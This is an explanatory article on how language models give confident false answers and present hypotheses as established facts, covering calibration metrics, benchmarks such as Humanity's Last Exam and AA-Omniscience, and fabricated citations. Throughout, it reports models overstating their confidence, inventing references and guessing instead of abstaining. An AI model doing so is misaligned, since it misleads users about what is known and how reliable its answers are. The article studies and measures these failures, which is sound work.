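# Confident false answers from language models, and their confusion of established facts with hypotheses

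## Two separate failures and the terms for judging them

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A model may cite a nonexistent court case in the same even tone it uses to give the boiling point of water. On scientific questions, it may also mislead by presenting a hypothesis from a journal as an established finding. People often call both problems "hallucination", but they need separate tests because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

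### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A three-hundred-word answer takes roughly four hundred steps. Many current models write out lengthy reasoning before the answer, and they produce it in the same way.

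The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The model learns grammar, style and many facts this way, because facts help to predict text. But pretraining rewards only matching the text, so a false sentence in the collection counts as much as a true one. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for answers that graders prefer. This stage can teach abstention, which means declining to answer or writing "I don't know", but it can also teach the model to guess instead.

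Many assistants use retrieval, a search step that fetches documents and adds them to the text the model continues from. This gives the model newer material and the reader something to check. The model still writes the answer token by token, however, and can misstate an accurate document or repeat a false one. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview (the summary above the search results) presented an April Fool's story about computers powered by microscopic bees as fact.

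None of these steps ties the smoothness of a sentence to its truth. Suppose a question asks for the year of an obscure experiment, and the model gives 1987 a probability of 0.3, 1988 a probability of 0.25, and spreads the rest over a dozen other years. The program picks 1987. "The experiment took place in 1987" reads exactly as it would have if the probability had been 0.99, and the reader never sees the 0.3. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that the errors of older, cruder models were often nonsense, which made them easy to spot.

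### False answers and mislabelled claims

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, but it is a hallucination because the reference text does not contain it. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a paper, a disease or an event. In another example from the survey, a model names "Sarah Collins in 2022" as the first person to reach Mars.

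Many hallucinations mention only real things but relate them wrongly. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration", when respiration breaks glucose down. Wang and colleagues prefer the word "confabulation", the clinical term for invented but coherent content, whereas "hallucination" in psychology means a false perception. They also object that researchers use "hallucination" and related terms inconsistently, but "hallucination" remains the usual word.

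The first failure is an answer that is false and sounds certain. The second is an answer that misstates the status of a claim found in the literature, for example by presenting a conjecture as an observation or a refuted idea as still viable.

Each failure can occur without the other. Suppose a user asks whether black holes exist, and the model correctly says they do but cites a plausible-looking paper that does not exist. The model has still presented an established fact as established, so its answer would get full marks on a test of whether it separates settled science from speculation.

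A real paper can illustrate the reverse case. In February 2023, KM3NeT, a neutrino telescope in the Mediterranean, recorded the most energetic neutrino ever detected. Shavit's *Record-breaking neutrino points to exploding primordial black hole* reports that Andrea Thamm, Joaquim Iguaz Juan, Michael Baker and their colleagues argued in *Physical Review Letters* that the particle *could* have come from the explosion of a primordial black hole, a small black hole left over from the early universe. Suppose a model writes that physicists have observed such an explosion, and cites the *Physical Review Letters* paper. The names and journal would be correct, so a check of the reference would find no error, even though the model had presented a possible explanation as an observation.

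Journalists also present hypotheses as facts. Кадук (2026), in *В космосе взорвалась черная дыра* ("A black hole exploded in space"), reported the conjecture as an event in the headline. Farrés (2026), in *Una partícula golpeó la Tierra con 100.000 veces la energía del acelerador*, covered the same idea but kept *podría* ("could") in the headline.

The second failure can occur without the first. Some statements that present a hypothesis as fact are also false, such as "physicists have observed an explosion." But "the neutrino came from an exploding black hole" might turn out to be true, and a model that stated it as fact would still have misled readers into thinking that researchers had shown it. The truth of the sentence depends on what happened in space, while its status depends on the evidence people have gathered so far. A model can also understate a claim's status. "Some scientists believe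 that black holes may exist" contains nothing false, but it presents an established fact as a hypothesis.

When a model is given the paper and changes "could" to "did", that also counts as a hallucination by the definition above, because the paper does not support the statement. The two categories overlap in this case, but they remain different things to test for.

### Five statuses, with examples from physics

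A claim's status, judged by the evidence, is established, contested, hypothetical, refuted or invented. Status applies to an exact sentence at a given date, not to a whole topic. The five examples below are all about black holes, so a model that has only learned to sound sure or unsure about black holes will get some of them wrong.

The claim that black holes exist is *established* because observation supports it and specialists no longer dispute it. Detectors have picked up gravitational waves from merging black holes since 2015, and radio astronomers published an image of a black hole's shadow in 2019. The nearest known black hole, Gaia BH1, is about 1,600 light years away, according to GeekWeek's *Fizycy stworzyli symulację czarnej dziury w laboratorium. Wyparowała na ich oczach*.

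A claim is *contested* when informed researchers disagree about it, or when the evidence is consistent with several explanations. One example is "An exploding primordial black hole produced the KM3NeT neutrino." Distefano (2026), in *KM3-230213A*, a review of the event, calls the neutrino's origin uncertain and puts its energy at about 220 peta-electronvolts, with a range from 72 to 2,600 that depends on the assumed spectrum. Active galaxies are among the candidate sources, but none of the 17 blazars, a type of active galaxy, found in the region of sky the neutrino could have come from has a statistically significant link to the event. Other detectors have seen nothing comparable. If such neutrinos arrived steadily from all directions, a mismatch this large between the instruments would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time, which favours a brief or localised source but doesn't distinguish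 between the two.

A black-hole explosion should have sent out other signals as well, but *Multi-messenger Constraints on a Primordial Black Hole Origin of the KM3-230213A Event* (2026) notes that no one has observed them. The explanation also assumes that primordial black holes exist and that black holes emit radiation, and observations have confirmed neither. An answer that states the explosion as fact therefore presents all three hypotheses as established.

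The existence of Hawking radiation is an example of a *hypothetical* claim, one that researchers have proposed or predicted but not observed. In 1974 Stephen Hawking proposed that black holes slowly lose energy by emitting particles. Starr (2026), in *Physicists Simulated a Black Hole in a Lab*, describes this radiation as a robust and widely accepted prediction that is currently impossible to observe directly. A claim can therefore be hypothetical even when, as in this case, most physicists probably believe it.

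Physicists have observed only an analogue of Hawking radiation. In *Backreaction of stimulated Hawking radiation in an optical analogue*, Procopio, Aguero-Santacruz and colleagues (2026) sent a strong light pulse through a glass fibre, where it acted as an event horizon for a second, weaker pulse. They measured radiation that the second pulse had stimulated, and signs of its effect on the first. They did not see the spontaneous emission from empty space that Hawking predicted, and they state that astronomers have never observed Hawking radiation. A model exposed to this paper, or to headlines about it, has plenty of material for the false sentence "scientists have observed a black hole evaporating".

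A *refuted* claim is one that somebody seriously considered and that the evidence now rules out. The contested claim above falls into this class if it is narrowed to "a primordial black hole exploded in the inner Solar System and produced the neutrino". *Electromagnetic Signatures From Primordial Black Holes in the Solar System* (2026) concludes that such an explosion, at a distance of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ parsecs (roughly eight times the distance from the Earth to the Sun), is "not a viable candidate". When the neutrino arrived, the LHAASO observatory did not have that part of the sky in view, and HAWC, which should have had it in view, was offline. But LHAASO should have detected gamma rays from a dying black hole that close before the neutrino arrived, and it recorded none from there.

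This refutation is fairly weak, because it depends on how well physicists can model the gamma rays from such an object. The evidence is stronger against the idea that the particle came from the Earth's atmosphere. Distefano puts the expected rate of atmospheric neutrinos at such energies at about one in 100,000 years. A muon from the atmosphere would have had to cross the equivalent of 300 kilometres of water, but even a far more energetic one stops within 60. The difference between "contested" and "refuted" is a matter of degree, and a fair test of a model should avoid borderline claims.

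Last, "black holes stop evaporating at the Velmar–Oduya limit" is an *invented* claim. The name is made up for this example, and no physicist has proposed such a limit. Unlike a refuted claim, an invented one has no published evidence against it, which a careless reader or a model may take as a point in its favour. The microscopic bees are a real example from outside physics. A satirist invented them, so the system did not fabricate anything, but it presented the invention as established, which is the second failure. Its answer was also false and confident, which is the first.

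### Internal confidence, stated confidence and tone

"Confident" can mean three things when applied to a model. *Internal confidence* is the probability that the model computes for an answer, like the 0.3 for 1987. *Stated confidence* is the certainty that the model reports when asked, usually as a percentage. *Tone* is how certain the wording sounds to a reader, and it is the only one of the three that most users see.

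*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence in 30 open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. On tasks with fixed options, it measured internal confidence as the probability of the option the model chose, and linguistic confidence as the score from 0 to 10 the model gave when asked. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two was 0.135, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. The correlation between averages over whole tasks was higher, at 0.48, but most of that came from pooling different kinds of model. Among models post-trained as assistants, it was practically zero. The 30 models do not include the commercial flagships of 2026, so these figures may not apply to the newest assistants.

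The gap is most obvious in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) express near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong, even though their internal activity contains usable information about which answers are right. One explanation, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) draws from earlier experiments, is that the stated confidence imitates how people express certainty in the training text and does not reflect the model's own uncertainty.

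Tone is little better as a guide to a model's internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed a model to give "perhaps" its own meaning, as long as it used the word consistently. For 13 models, they estimated internal confidence by asking each question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the old one, then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge. For GPT-5, from August 2025, these averages differed from the internal confidence of new sentences by 0.11 on the same set of questions and by 0.26 on other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, the differences were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. This is less impressive than it looks, because its hedges all fell within a narrow range of confidence, which limits how far the averages can be off.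 The prompt also told the models to hedge when uncertain, so their tone in ordinary use may reflect internal confidence even less.

Testing one kind of confidence therefore does not show whether the others are reliable. The usual standard is calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. About 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. A model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated even if it reports 95% confidence every time a user asks for a percentage. Agreement between two kinds of confidence does not prove that either is reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that internal and stated confidence were unusually well aligned on a task about humorous misspellings of names, although accuracy was relatively low.

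A claim's status, meaning whether it is an established fact or a hypothesis, can't be expressed as a probability. A model might reasonably say there is a 95% chance that black holes in space emit Hawking radiation, but it should also be almost certain that nobody has observed them doing so. A reader who sees only the 95% can't tell whether it reflects a strong prediction or a measurement.

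## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether a model is calibrated, because even a calibrated model gets some confident answers wrong. To measure calibration, a tester chooses questions with known answers, obtains a confidence for each of the model's answers, grades the answers, and compares the grades with the confidences. Choices at each step affect the result, sometimes by more than the difference between models.

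### Questions with checkable answers

Graders must decide quickly whether an answer is right, so most tests use questions that can be answered with a name, a date, a number or a letter from a list. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* includes an example from that test, which asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. Hardly anyone knows the answer, but anyone with the answer key can grade a reply. People mostly ask assistants for longer answers, such as an explanation with thirty separate claims, and good calibration on short facts doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer answers.

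The questions also have to be hard enough. If a model gets 97% of them right, it can give 100% confidence every time and be off by only three points, which looks nearly as good as giving low confidence only on the 3% it gets wrong.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

When the model dates an obscure experiment to 1987, the tester can read the probability of "1987" directly if the developer makes the *token probabilities* available, which some do not. This requires nothing extra and comes closest to measuring internal confidence. It works best on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. In free answers, "1987", "In 1987" and "It was 1987" share the probability even though they mean the same thing, and a long sentence gets a tiny probability because the calculation multiplies many numbers below one. If a model reasons before answering and writes "so the year must be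 1987", the probability of repeating 1987 in the answer is close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak. To avoid the problem with wording, the tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True".

Asking for a *stated percentage* works with any assistant and an answer of any length, and ordinary users can do it too. But the number is generated text, and may only imitate the way people express certainty. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper in favour of models built on numerical records, points out that developers can correct the number from outside the model. They rescale the percentages using a separate set of questions with known answers, though a correction fitted to one kind of question may not suit another.

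It also matters whether the model is asked for its confidence before or after it answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test in which the model first estimates its chance of answering correctly, and the tester compares that estimate with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question. This tests whether a model can predict its own success, and a model could plausibly do well at that but badly at judging an answer it has already written, or the reverse.

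*Graded wording* ("almost certainly", "probably", "perhaps") is closest to what readers see, but the tester has to turn the words into numbers. A fixed table in which "probably" means 70% builds in the tester's own reading of the word. Liu and Cohan avoided this by letting the meaning of each hedge vary between models, but a model can pass such a test by consistently using "perhaps" for answers that are nearly always right, which would mislead most readers. Wording is also a coarse measure, because an answer without a hedge gives the tester very little information about the model's confidence.

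The last way is to ask the same question ten times, with the random choice of tokens switched on, and measure *agreement among repeated answers*. The tester needs neither the token probabilities nor the model's report on itself. It costs ten times as much, and somebody has to decide when two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, handed that decision to a second model, which puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is then

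$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$. If all ten answers give 1987 in different wordings, there is one group and the entropy is zero. If three answers give 1987, three give 1988 and the other four each name a different year, the entropy is about 1.64. The maximum for ten answers is 2.30, when no two agree.

High entropy is a good sign that the model is guessing, but low entropy is weaker evidence that an answer is true. A model that learned a common misconception in training will repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and do not claim that it catches consistent ones.

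### Grading, and three numbers for the comparison

When there are 2,500 or 6,000 answers to mark, testers usually have another model grade them. The grader has to handle near misses. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) counts 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because that model agreed with human graders more often than the others tested.

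Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which six are right, and ten at 60%, of which five are right. Its average confidence is 75% but its accuracy is only 55%, so it is overconfident. Three standard metrics measure different aspects of this problem.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

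$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

The gaps here are 0.30 and 0.10, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20, meaning the stated confidence is off by 20 points on average. A low ECE doesn't mean the confidences are useful. If the model had given 55% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell from the confidences which answers to trust. Small tests also inflate ECE. On a twenty-question test like this one, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of just under 0.10 on average, because the accuracy of a group of ten varies by chance.

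The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 5.9, or 0.295 when averaged over the twenty answers. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25, so this model's percentages are worse than no information. The four wrong answers at 90% account for more than half of the total.

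The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by giving its true chance of being right. But the score also depends on how much the model knows. A calibrated model that is right half the time scores 0.25 if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. One that is right 10% of the time, and states 10% confidence each time, scores 0.09. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

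*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example contains 11 right and 9 wrong answers, which make 99 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 30 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 20, and the two are tied in 49, so AUROC is 54.5/99, or about 0.55.

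AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Replacing every 90% in the example with 60% and every 60% with 50% would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.245, but leave AUROC at 0.55. Assigning 55% to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.2475, so the corrected percentages are barely better than a constant. The model's overconfidence is easy to repair, unlike its poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE matters to someone deciding how far to trust a 90% answer, while a high AUROC matters to someone choosing which twenty of a hundred answers to check by hand.

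### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They measured the probabilities the models gave to each answer letter on multiple-choice questions and found that the largest models were well calibrated, as long as the question listed the options in a familiar lettered format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The models could also judge fairly well whether their own open-ended answers were true, and did better after seeing several of their own alternative answers. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

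Those results mostly concern pretrained models, and post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The ECE, measured from token probabilities, rose from 0.007 to 0.074. An error of about seven percentage points is still small, but it is about ten times the original, and it appeared in the version people used. According to *Position*, more recent work has found that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training driven by rewards, can also make stated confidence less well calibrated.

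In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several open models to state a percentage confidence with each answer. Most of the percentages were between 80 and 100, typically in multiples of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. Methods based on the models' internal probabilities did only slightly better, with AUROC rising from 0.522 to 0.605 in the comparison the paper highlights.

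Semantic entropy gave a clearer improvement. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of model and question set, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, and 0.698 for the true-or-false method. At an AUROC of 0.79, a wrong answer is still rated at least as trustworthy as a right one in about one out of five pairs. These models are several generations old, so the comparison between methods is probably a better guide to today's systems than the absolute figures.

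### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

For newer models, the most useful series of figures comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence percentage, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, grades the answers. The published calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap (the root mean square), so large gaps count for more. In the twenty-question example, it would be 0.22 instead of 0.20.

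When *Humanity's Last Exam* appeared in January 2025, the models got less than 10% of its questions right, with calibration errors above 80 points. By August 2025, the most accurate entry on Scale AI's leaderboard for the test had reached 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50 points. In late November 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test was right 54.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 39 points.

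Rising accuracy alone accounts for some of this apparently steady progress in calibration. A model that claimed 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of 100 minus its accuracy, so its error would shrink as its accuracy rose, even if its confidence never changed. The last column of the table gives 100 minus accuracy for some of the models that Wikipedia lists with Scale's results of 1 May 2026.

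| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

By this standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model in the table, did hardly better than if it had claimed certainty every time. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did 17 or 18 points better than if they had done so. Amazon's Nova Pro had by far the worst error, but it still improved on constant certainty by more than Gemini did.

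Accuracy does not determine calibration either. Two entries on the November leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% but calibration errors of 20 and 51. An error of 20 on questions this difficult suggests that overconfidence on hard questions is not inevitable in language models. The leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, but no calibration error, so this test only partly covers the newest generation.

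Smaller studies have tested somewhat newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on agentic question answering, in which a model gathers evidence before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, gave an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores were between 90% and 100%, so they give a user little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores. It was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. But the harder condition had only 122 scored answers from Fable 5, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

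*ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 unpublished questions to 15 models and compared Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, but this is a modest result because only one person was tested.

### AA-Omniscience and the choice to abstain

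A model can also show how confident it is by answering or declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests that decision with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to generate the questions from authoritative sources and to revise or drop ambiguous ones. For instance, the system revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. An example question in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) is in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The model has no search tool, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

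With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the two main measures are

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\quad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. A model with probability $q$ of being right therefore gains $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ points on average by answering, and should answer only when $q$ is above 50%. The index tests calibration only around that threshold. It can't distinguish a model that correctly estimates its chance of being right at 60% from one that overestimates it at 99%, since both should answer.

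The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, and not among the answers it gave. In November 2025, GPT-5 in its high-reasoning setting had a rate of 81%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, and Haiku answered 16%. These figures imply that about 56% of GPT-5's definite answers were wrong, and about 58% of Haiku's, so Haiku's answers were no more reliable even though it abstained much more often.

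At launch, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Days later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points above that of Grok 4, which had shared the lead in accuracy at 39%. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more than four-fifths of the time instead of abstaining. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

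Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which replaced the original version in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so scores from the two versions are not comparable, but the change makes the improvement since 2025 more impressive. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The table combines published figures with others calculated from them, so the last digits are approximate.

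| Model | Version | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Definite answers that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39 | 49 | 81 | 56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11 | 7 |

One of the best-informed models of autumn 2026 still gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, even though the prompt told it to abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly, but only about one in fourteen of its definite answers was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three scorers, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

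Which of these is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, found that two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave satisfactory answers to 38.8% of questions. But Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on most of the rest. On the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, and a model that declines that often is of limited use.

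### What the developers publish

Developers report factuality tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions, the model was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time, which leaves about 27% wrong. When it lacked the right answer, it admitted this in only about a third of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had been right on 41% of the questions. Mythos Preview also got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of an OpenAI set of short factual questions, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, but those two scores count only correct answers and don't measure how often the model abstained.

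OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points about the model's safety that the company considers most important. They cover hacking ability, resistance to manipulation, alignment and monitoring, but not factual accuracy. OpenAI also cautions that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards, because datasets and graders change over time. Outside tests are therefore a better basis for comparing models from different companies, including Google's. AA-Omniscience, for example, tested Gemini 4 and Claude with the same questions and rules.

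### Harder questions and a wider gap

In most tests, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows as questions get harder. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found them overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people as the hard-easy effect.

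Scale AI found that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 was underconfident on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. It was right 96.7% of the time but gave an average confidence of 84%. Its calibration error was 24 points, higher than that of o3-mini, which gave an average confidence of 100% and was right 96.2% of the time. A model that gives lower percentages on every question will look better calibrated on a hard test and worse on an easy one, without being any better at telling hard questions from easy ones. A good calibration score on a single hard test could therefore come from general caution.

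In the most extreme case, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which remained from a set of 100 after an audit. The model estimated its chance of resolving a conjecture at 61.7% on average, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between those two percentages, so the model was overconfident at practically every level of confidence it used. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351, whereas assigning a 10% chance to every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.

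Predicting success on an open problem is an unusual task, and the model had no record of similar attempts to base its estimate on. Resolving nine such conjectures is also remarkable in itself. The stated confidence did respond to difficulty, since 62% is far below the 98% that GPT-5.6 Sol gave on ordinary questions, but it fell much less than accuracy did. This is probably how the hard-easy effect arises in many models. If a model gives 95% confidence on every question, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy widens on hard questions only because its accuracy falls.

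### How a test can mislead

Some answer keys contain errors, which can make a model look overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be incorrect, and according to Wikipedia the test's own team partly confirmed this. If 30% of a key were wrong, a model that knew every answer and was rightly certain of it would score 70% and have a calibration error of 30 points. The effect on the whole exam is much smaller, because chemistry and biology make up about 18% of the questions. Errors at that rate in those subjects alone could explain only about five of the 40 to 50 points of calibration error that leading models show. The organisers have since launched a continually corrected version and a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond.

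The way testers select hard questions can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence will get about 100 wrong. If a test builder keeps only those questions, the model will show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on the test. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. AA-Omniscience also used models' results to choose its questions. The calibration errors above 80 reported at the launch of Humanity's Last Exam therefore probably overstate the overconfidence of the models used for filtering. Later models were not used to filter the questions, so some of their apparent progress may come from that difference.

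Multiple-choice tests tend to err in the other direction. With four options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time, and a model that can rule out two options is right half the time without knowing the answer. The options can also reveal a mistake. If the model calculates 42 and the options are 12, 17, 20 and 31, the mismatch indicates an error. When a user asks the same question in a chat window, there are no options to check against, so the model answers 42.

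A random guesser can also get a better Brier score than a much more accurate model. Someone who picks among four options at random and always gives 25% confidence scores 0.1875. A model that is right 70% of the time but always gives 95% confidence scores about 0.27, which is worse, although its answers are far more useful. *ConfidenceBench* found several models with reasonable accuracy whose Brier scores were worse than a calibrated random guesser's.

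Finally, a pooled score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and the model gives 80% confidence on all of them. It gets every easy question right and 60 of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is then 80%, which matches its confidence, so the pooled calibration error is zero. But the model is 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones, and the two errors cancel. Michael and colleagues' findings suggest that such cancelling is common, because many models err in opposite directions on easy and hard material. Testers can only see it if they report results separately for each level of difficulty. They should also separate results by subject, since a model may be well calibrated on law and badly calibrated on medicine, and a particular user may ask about only one of them.

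## Counting references and details that the model invents

Calibration tests count all wrong answers, not only fabrications. Counting fabrications alone is harder, because a tester has to show that a disease, an event or a quotation does not exist anywhere. Invented references to scientific papers are easier to count, because publishers register most papers under a permanent identifier, usually a DOI (digital object identifier), and public indexes list them by title. A tester can check in seconds whether a cited paper exists, without judging the rest of the answer.

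### From a list of references to a fabrication rate

The tester asks the model for references with title, authors, journal, year and identifier, then searches for each title in several indexes, because no single index is complete. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, which covers biomedicine, and the broader Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They treated any title with a similarity of at least 0.90 to an indexed one, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a possible match, because requiring an exact match would count a real reference as invented if the model dropped a hyphen. They then reviewed every possible match by hand, since two different papers can have nearly the same title.

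Stricter matching can more than double the share of references counted as hallucinated. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models and scored each match out of 100, based mostly on the title and partly on the authors and year. With a pass mark of 80, 42% of the references counted as hallucinated, but with a pass mark of 65, only 17% did. Naser then had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between the two marks, and it judged 71 of them real. The paper's main results use the stricter mark and range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the references counted as hallucinated in those results are therefore probably real papers with garbled details.

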